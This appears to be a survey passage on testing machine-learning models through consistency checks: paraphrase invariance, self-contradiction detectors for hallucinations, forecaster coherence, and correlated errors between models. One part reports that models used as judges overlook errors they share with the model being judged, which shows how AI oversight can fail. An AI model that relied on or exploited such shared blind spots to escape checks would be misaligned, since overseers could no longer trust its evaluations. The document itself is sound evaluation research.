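When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, the share of nested-negation questions it answered correctly in all five versions rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", that share fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and all 119 counted as wrong. Gu and Chen blame excessive caution, but the questions may be part of the problem. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorns are white, because there may be no unicorns. If some of the questions depend on this kind of inference, the model's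 caution was justified on those.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.7% and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 55.8%, while some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If 6 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 4 go the other way, accuracy falls by two points even though ten answers changed.

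Opinions and explanations also seem fairly steady. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same moral verdict to both versions in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rates could be well below 90%.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) covers 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, with 30 runs of each prompt and five reformulations of each question. Both models' answers stayed similar in meaning across runs and reformulations. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's consistency score was higher across reformulations than across repeated runs of one prompt, so rewording added no visible inconsistency. Answers could still score as similar despite a small but important difference, such as a different dose.

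Creative tasks are more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of alien creatures that models invent. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the request, with ten responses to each new wording. The wordings were not exactly equivalent (one says that the creature "evolved" on its planet), so this spread is not a violation rate. It still suggests that rankings of models on open-ended tasks should use more than one prompt.

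### Agents

An agent can book a meeting in many ways, so comparing its messages word for word would mostly produce false alarms. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states instead. Two task descriptions form a metamorphic pair if they should lead to the same meeting in the calendar, whatever steps the agent takes. For multi-agent systems, Terragni proposes the relation that reordering calls to the agents should not change the final answer if their tasks are independent.

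The tester also needs to know how often an agent succeeds when the input stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures how consistent an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are over repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent books the right meeting in 8 of 10 attempts with one wording and 7 of 10 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

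de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven open-weight models on 19 science problems, each in eight versions. They compared each answer with a reference solution and called a response stable if its similarity score moved by less than 0.05. Between 27% and 80% of responses were stable, depending on the model. Each model answered each version only once, with some randomness in its choice of words, so part of the instability is probably chance. A limit of 1,024 tokens may also have cut off the longer answers.

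De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust, but their stability rates support this in only one of three families. The smaller Qwen3 model was more stable than the larger one (80% against 70%), but the larger model was more stable in the Hermes family (67% against 51%) and the gpt-oss family (65% against 27%). They describe the models as agents, but the models only had to solve written problems, so there were no end states to compare.

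## Can contradictions reveal that a language model's answer is false?

When a language model contradicts itself, at least one of its statements must be false, so a tester can detect a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have used this to look for false statements of fact, and to test forecasts, chess evaluations and bail decisions that are hard to check otherwise. But the approach misses many errors. MetaQA, a tool that looks for such contradictions, found about half of GPT-4o's false answers to factual questions. Models that contradict themselves less tend to forecast better, but making a model's forecasts consistent with each other does little to improve their accuracy.

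### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win, so at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example and describes checking for such contradictions as a form of metamorphic testing.

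When two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the tester doesn't learn which. Both may be wrong, as when a model gives a writer's birthplace as Kyoto in one reply and Osaka in another, and the writer was born in Tokyo. But if a model accepts both a statement and its exact negation, exactly one of the two judgments is wrong.

To use this logic, a tester needs questions whose answers constrain each other and a way to decide whether two replies conflict. Arithmetic can show whether numerical replies conflict, but when the replies are sentences, another program has to compare their meanings, and it can make mistakes, as it sometimes does in paraphrase tests.

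### Asking the same question again

The simplest related question to ask a model is the same question again. SelfCheckGPT collects several replies to one question and scores the first by how poorly the others support it. If the model is guessing a date, for example, it may give a different one each time. The method needs no database of facts and no access to the model's internals.

Contradictions cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, give the example of a model that said humans typically use about 10% of their brains. Most of its further replies repeated this, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of only 0.2, where 1 means almost certainly false. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer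 as models grow, but errors that repeat stay as common or become more so.

### Drowzee: questions derived from known facts

Asking different questions about the same matter may expose an error that repeating one question does not. Drowzee, a tool described by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), derives such questions from about 1.65 million facts taken from Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia. The facts cover 54,483 people, places and other things, and each has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Kyoto, located in, Japan".

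A logic program then applies five rules to produce new facts:

- If a statement is true, its negation is false.
- Some relations are symmetric, so if A is different from B, B is different from A.
- Some relations have an inverse, so if a horse is bigger than a cat, a cat is smaller than a horse.
- Some relations are transitive, so if A is in B and B is in C, A is in C.
- The program can chain these steps together. From the careers of two soldiers, for example, it can work out that they served in the same war.

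Templates turn each new fact into yes-or-no questions, including some with the opposite meaning. If the answer to "Could Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease share similar symptoms?" is yes, the answer to whether their symptoms are totally different must be no. The model answers the questions and lists the facts it relied on.

Drowzee checks this list because a model can give a correct "yes" based on false claims. One question asked whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, and a small Llama 2 model correctly answered yes. But its response also included the claims that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars.

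To compare the model's list with the facts behind the question, Drowzee extracts the relations from each and computes

$$\frac{|E_{reply} \cap E_{facts}|}{|E_{reply} \cup E_{facts}|}$$

which is the number of relations that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. It does the same for the people and things that the relations connect. If either figure is below 0.8, Drowzee reports a hallucination, the usual word for a plausible but false statement by a language model. (It accepts "I don't know" as an honest answer.) As the formula stands, a reply with all four expected relations and two more that are also true would score 4/6, or 0.67, and Drowzee would report it.

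The researchers put 7,200 questions to six models. GPT-4 hallucinated on 24.7% of them, ChatGPT on 42.1%, and the worst model on 59.8%. The models had the most trouble with questions from the transitive rule. Drowzee judged all 100 hand-checked cases correctly. FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and looks each one up, got 97% right, and the checking methods of three existing benchmarks got 82% to 89%. A hundred cases are too few to show that Drowzee is more accurate than FActScore.

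Because the facts are known, a failure shows that this particular answer or its reasoning is wrong, which a contradiction alone cannot show. In effect, the logic program is an easy way to make labels. But Drowzee can test a model only on what the database covers, and outdated entries produce false alarms. A follow-up, *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), adds rules about time and tests nine models with the same collection of facts.

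### MetaQA: the model judges its own answer

MetaQA, the tool by Yang and colleagues, checks a model's answer without comparing it to known facts. It prompts the model for a short answer to a question, then has the same model write several sentences that mean the same as the answer and several that deny it. It then prompts the model to judge whether each sentence is true, one at a time. If the original answer was correct, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the denials.

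The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j}{N+M}$$

where s_i is 1 if the model rejects rewording i, and a_j is 1 if it accepts denial j. "Not sure" counts as 0.5 and anything else as 0. Suppose there are five rewordings and five denials. The model rejects four of the rewordings, accepts three of the denials and is unsure about one. The score is (4 + 3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75, and MetaQA reports any answer that scores at least 0.5. The claim about 10% of the brain also scored 0.75. The model had produced the myth when answering the question, but mostly rejected it when asked directly whether it was true.

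Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions and four models. For GPT-4o, averaged over three sets of questions, 70% of the answers MetaQA reported as false were in fact false, and it found 50% of all the false answers. SelfCheckGPT's figures were 63% and 31%. On Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, a score combining the two measures was 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

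These figures may overstate the benefit to a user. GPT-4o gave false answers to 18% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. MetaQA found 46% of these false answers, and 74% of the answers it reported were false. For every 1,000 answers, it would therefore report about 112, of which 83 would be false. About 97 of the remaining 888 answers, or 11%, would also be false. With SelfCheckGPT, about 15% of the remaining answers would be false.

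The comparison may also be a little unfair to sampling. SelfCheckGPT depends on variety among its samples, which the temperature setting controls. Yang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 for all their experiments, which makes a model's replies nearly identical, but they also say that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. On GPT-3.5, SelfCheckGPT used slightly more text than MetaQA, about 18 times as much per question as the plain answer, compared with about 16 times for MetaQA.

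### When the judge is wrong as well

MetaQA uses the same model to answer a question and to check the answer, so the model may repeat its mistake. If it consistently treats a false claim as true, it will accept every rewording of the claim and reject every denial, and the false answer will score 0. The model can also write bad test sentences. One sentence meant to deny that humans use only 10% of their brains was "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the claim. The model rightly rejected it, and MetaQA counted the rejection in the false answer's favour.

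Using many sentences limits the effect of a single bad one, and MetaQA did better with more sentences, up to about ten. Judging each sentence separately also helps keep the first answer from influencing the verdict. Neither measure catches an error that the model repeats however it is asked. For such errors, *Too Consistent to Detect* recommends adding a second model, because different models often repeat different errors. Its detector combines evidence from the internal activity of both models, and did much better on repeated errors in three families of models. It would presumably still miss a falsehood that both models learned.

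Forecasts avoid part of the problem, because no judge is needed to see that two numbers don't add up.

### Forecasts and sure losses

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, that it has a 55% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%. Now suppose one bet pays $1 if the event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. By the model's forecasts, the first bet is worth $0.60 and the second $0.55. If the model bought both at those prices, it would spend $1.15 and get back $1, because exactly one of the bets wins, so it would lose $0.15 whether or not the event happened.

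The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*. A tester can therefore measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit. Andrews limits the total stakes to 1, which here means half a unit on each bet, and the guaranteed profit is 0.075.

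Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a related measure. Their imaginary bookmaker changes its prices as people bet, so the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. For an event and its negation, with forecasts p and q, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 60% and 55% score 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% score. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057, because a 1% forecast is a much stronger claim than a 50% one.

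### Does inconsistency predict forecasting error?

Paleka and colleagues built ten such checks and ran them on forecasters based on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took questions from prediction websites and made others from news articles, and a language model combined these into related questions such as "Will both A and B happen?" They knew how the original questions had turned out, so they also computed each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

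The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, nor too unlikely given both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
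| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Inconsistency predicted error, but how well depended heavily on the check. The conditional check may have done best partly because it is hard to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

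Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others, which explains part of the correlation. The forecasters' error rates on a general college-level exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. The correlation for the checks is across forecasters, so it can help someone choose between two models before any of the events have happened, but it doesn't show which of one model's forecasts are wrong.

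Good reasoning models still failed often. For example, o1-mini exceeded the limit on 58% of the negation checks from the websites and 52% of those from the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models scored very well on two simple checks. However, these checks compared only the possible outcomes of a single event, which is probably easier than keeping answers to separate questions consistent. A language model also identified which outcomes implied which others, so the scores depend on its judgment.

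### Chess positions and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to test models that are better than people at a task, such as chess programs. Nobody can say exactly how good a chess position is for White, but some pairs of positions must be equally good. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating the board doesn't change the position's value. If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the value either.

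Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far above human level and scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that turned out to be a blunder. After the move was played, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%.

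Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Testing that repeatedly varied the worst positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random testing, but fewer small ones. Leela still wins its games, so such blunders are rare enough not to matter much in play. They would matter more in a system that makes each important decision once.

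The bail test used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects. People disagree about who should get bail, but a longer record should not help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse, and asked GPT-3.5 to decide. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

They also tested a classifier that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its prediction. When they paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped to "violation", while 7% of its "violation" predictions flipped to "no violation". They checked the paraphrases by hand but concede they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

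In their forecasting test, GPT-4 strongly violated the paraphrase relation on 12.5% of questions and Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, on 58.8%. The researchers also asked identical questions four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so repeated sampling would have missed most of them.

### Consistent without being more accurate

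A model rewarded for consistency may learn to give consistent answers without becoming more accurate. Andrews accepts this objection to using the laws of probability in training. A model can obey all of those laws and still have terrible beliefs, so developers need other evidence too.

Making a model more consistent on one check does not reliably make it more consistent on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes' rule check.

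Paleka and colleagues tried correcting the forecasts afterwards. Their program asks a model related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent forecasts that a bettor would use against them. It turns 60% for an event and 55% for its opposite into about 53% and 47%. Under the scoring rule behind their measure, the new pair scores better in total whether or not the event happens. But the guaranteed gain is only the 0.023 calculated above, and if the event happens, 53% is a worse forecast than 60%. In their experiments with GPT-4o mini, the correction made the model more consistent on the checks used for it, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

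Training on real outcomes seems to work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on how events turned out also reduced its contradictions, although consistency was not the aim. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained for both accuracy and consistency. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the opposite question and a chain of events in which each implies the next. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answered them all. A smaller model then read the questions, answers and the forecaster's reasoning, and gave new forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

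The table compares this with other ways of improving the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. The last column covers outcomes that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

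The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. Averaging ten runs was more accurate than either. When the researchers hid the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, its accuracy gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from making the numbers consistent. Most of the improvement therefore came from rereading the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts.

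## Which errors stay hidden when a model is consistent?

These tests reveal an error when the answers conflict, but passing them shows only that the answers are consistent. An error stays hidden when a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of an input, or when it ignores a change that should have altered its answer. Differential testing misses errors that both systems make, and different language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

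### What a pass rules out

Suppose a relation requires a model to give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. The tester can group each sentence with all its rewordings. A model satisfies the relation if it gives a single answer within each group, even if that answer is wrong. With three possible labels and ten groups, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to give each group one label. All of them pass every test of this relation, but only one is correct.

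The simplest example is a model that always answers "neutral" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. It never violates an invariance relation, but it is wrong two thirds of the time if the three possible answers are equally common. Real models are more accurate, but consistent errors are still common in them. In the LLMORPH study, metamorphic testing missed about 73% of the wrong answers.

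Some directional tests also miss the always-neutral model. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet must not make a sentiment score more positive, and a score that never changes meets that requirement. A hospital model that gives every patient the same risk of dying also passes the test that makes the patient ten years older. A relation can catch such models only if it requires the output to change. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues includes some, for example that adding a negation must change the answer and that adding emphasis must strengthen the sentiment. But its most common requirement is that the output stay the same.

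Some wrong models still satisfy relations that require the output to change. A sentiment model that always swaps "positive" and "negative" changes its answer whenever it should, so only a test that specifies the direction of the change catches it. A model that scores every text 0.3 too high passes that test as well.

Exact mathematics has the same gap. A sine program that always returns 0 satisfies all four of these rules:

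- sin(π − x) = sin x
- sin(−x) = −sin x
- sin(x + 2π) = sin x
- sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x

Adding the rule sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 exposes a program that always returns 0, because 0 + 0 is not 1. But a program that returns −sin x satisfies all five rules, even though its sign is wrong at every angle whose sine isn't zero. Checking one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, catches this error.

### Ignoring changes that matter

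A network can also be too stable, keeping its answer when a change to the input changes the correct one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe such errors in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An ordinary invariance test can't find them because it only uses input changes that shouldn't affect the correct answer.

To produce different-looking images that a model scores identically, researchers built an ImageNet classifier whose calculations can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as the scores for the 1,000 classes, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one photo with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photo but got exactly the first photo's scores. The network's error rate on ordinary photos was 29.5%, close to that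 of a standard design. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure in a conventional network.

These pictures show how little of an image the scores may depend on, but they are artificial, so they don't show how often the problem occurs with real photos. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the problem on the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that separate the classes but not for using all of them.

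Making a network more stable can make this worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers trained to keep their answers when no pixel changes by more than ε. The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether the image's meaning has changed. Shifting a digit one pixel sideways or rotating it changes some pixels by 1 but leaves it the same digit, while a skilled editor can often turn one digit into another without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. A classifier that is stable only up to 0.3 may therefore fail on the shifted digit. One that is stable up to 1 must give every image the same answer, because any image can be turned into any other within that limit.

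A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They then altered handwritten digits and asked 40 people to label them. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, an automatic method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and editing by hand changed it for 88%. One existing classifier has a mathematical proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even after the digit has become a different one.

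When automatic alterations within a limit of 0.3 changed a digit's label, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 33% of the altered images, and one trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. This comparison uses only a few dozen images, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such errors than undefended ones.

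When testers repair a network by training it on the failures they found, some of the altered images may have changed class. Training on those images with their old labels teaches the network to ignore a difference it should notice. Odena and Goodfellow limited changes to 0.4 per pixel in their search for disagreements. That limit does not guarantee that an image keeps its label, although random noise is much less likely than a careful editor to turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made classifiers agree with people more often, but classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse than undefended ones.

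### The arithmetic of missed errors

Differential testing catches the always-neutral model easily, because any reasonable second model will disagree with it. It misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. The share of model A's errors that a comparison with model B misses is therefore

$$P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

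Suppose that models A and B sort inputs into ten classes and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, B is wrong on 10% of A's errors and gives the same wrong class as A in 1/9 of those cases. The comparison then misses 0.1 × 1/9, or about 1.1%, of A's errors. If B is instead wrong on half of A's errors and gives the same wrong class in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of A's errors.

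The table shows both cases for 10,000 inputs.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by model A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs that both get wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Same wrong answer from both | 11 | 300 |
| Disagreements the tester sees | 1,889 | 1,200 |

The models with shared errors disagree less, so they look more reliable to a tester who sees only the last row. They are only as accurate as the other models, and 27 times as many of their errors stay hidden.

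Yes-or-no questions are the worst case because they have only one wrong answer, so models that are all wrong always agree and their error stays hidden. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%), and comparing the models would not have flagged any of these errors.

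### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers debated whether agreement between programs shows that they are correct long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating an output as correct whenever both versions agreed. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same inputs.

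Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

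Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent, going by the statistics in the paper. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all occurred in programs from both universities. In one case, several students forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the reference point either between the other two or at one end.

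A comparison could catch some of the 1,255 joint failures, because each program produced 241 results per test and two programs could fail the same test in different ways. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some of them described it inaccurately.

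Coding agents have since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five agent systems running 23 models write programs in three languages from the same specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected. Most of the programs that failed did so because they calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required checking whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size. Three points that almost lie on a line can fit inside a small circle even though the circle that passes through them is enormous.

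Programs from different agents often failed on the same inputs. Among the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times.

In tests on 224 programming problems with twelve models, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that LLM-written programs tended to fail together (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases,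 such as the largest allowed input, where testers most often look for differences.

### Shared errors between language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may also learn the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no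 public link between them.

These percentages measure only the second factor in the formula, the chance that two wrong answers match. To measure similarity as a whole, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate. A κ_p of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The published version uses the models' probabilities for each option, but this example uses only their final answers. The two ten-class models with shared errors agree on 88% of inputs, and independent models would agree on 81.1%, so κ_p is 0.069/0.189, or about 0.36.

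Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Testers would most like to use an accurate second model, but that is also the kind most likely to share the first model's errors.

The same problem affects tests in which one model judges another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that both models gave. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%.

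Some newer measurements are higher still. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A tester who checked every question on which the models disagreed would find nearly all the errors, but there may be very many such questions.

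Numerical answers show the same tendency. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.591. If n estimates all have correlation r with one another, averaging them is about as useful as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 30 models, that is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or 1.65.

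*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If three forecasters all sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 percentage points without having made a mistake.

Multiple-choice results may also exaggerate how many false beliefs models share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) finds that, across the models tested, the largest source of patterns in their errors was a tendency to choose particular answer letters. Two models that both favour option C when unsure will often agree on a wrong answer without sharing a false belief. Testers can check for this by asking each question several times with the options reordered each time.

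Different models seem to share fewer errors on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* studies errors that a model repeats in all 15 of its sampled answers. A method that relies on variation between samples separated other errors from correct answers well, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated an error. A free-form question has many possible wrong answers, so a match is less likely than among four options. The test was also strict, since the Llama model had to repeat the error in every sample.

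### Two frameworks, one faulty routine

Frameworks can share errors more directly, by running the same code. On NVIDIA graphics cards, PyTorch and TensorFlow both use NVIDIA's libraries, such as cuDNN, for many operations. If a library routine returns a wrong number, both frameworks return it, and a comparison between them passes. Comparing eager mode with compiled code also misses the error if both call that routine. A comparison with the CPU is more useful here because the CPU usually runs different code.

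A metamorphic relation can miss a fault that affects both of the computations it compares. Suppose a matrix multiplication routine returns exactly twice the right answer, so that M(A, B) = 2AB. The routine still satisfies the rule that A(B + C) equals AB + AC, since both sides double. It also satisfies the rule that (AB)C equals A(BC), since both sides are four times too large. Multiplying A by the identity matrix exposes the fault, because the routine returns 2A instead of A.

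Shared code is one reason framework bugs survive testing, but it was not the main one in the PyTorch compiler study, where five tools together found 33.8% of the bugs.

### Finding what the tests miss

Testers can reduce the number of hidden errors by choosing relations that miss different errors. An invariance test needs to be paired with a test that requires the output to change, so that a model can't pass both by ignoring its input. Where exact values are known, checking a few of them can rule out whole families of wrong programs. For example, checking one value of the sine rules out a family of wrong sine programs.

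Changing the method of checking may expose more hidden errors than adding another similar model. *Theoria* (2026) compares three checkers of written solutions to problems, one that examines each step as a rewriting of the step before and two that judge the solution as a whole. At least one checker erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Two incorrect specifications were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time when written in the same formal language and 21.9% when written in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

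A second model gives a modest improvement over asking the first one again. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on whether programs failed together, and changing the programming language had only a small effect. A very different model may also be a worse one, and the tester then has to check the disagreements its errors cause.

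None of these methods shows how many errors remain. To estimate that, the tester has to label some inputs that the methods did not flag. For model judges, Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

The two ten-class models with shared errors agreed on 8,800 of 10,000 inputs and were wrong together on 300 of those, or 3.4%. If the tester labels 200 of the 8,800 at random and finds seven errors, the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 7%, or about 120 to 620 hidden errors. If the tester finds no errors in the 200, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 130 errors. The estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample, and the tester needs a new sample after any substantial change to either model.

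The labels also have to be more accurate than the models. In the study of rough estimates by small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong. If the same share of the tester's 200 labels were wrong, about 11 labeling mistakes would look like model errors, more than the seven real ones.
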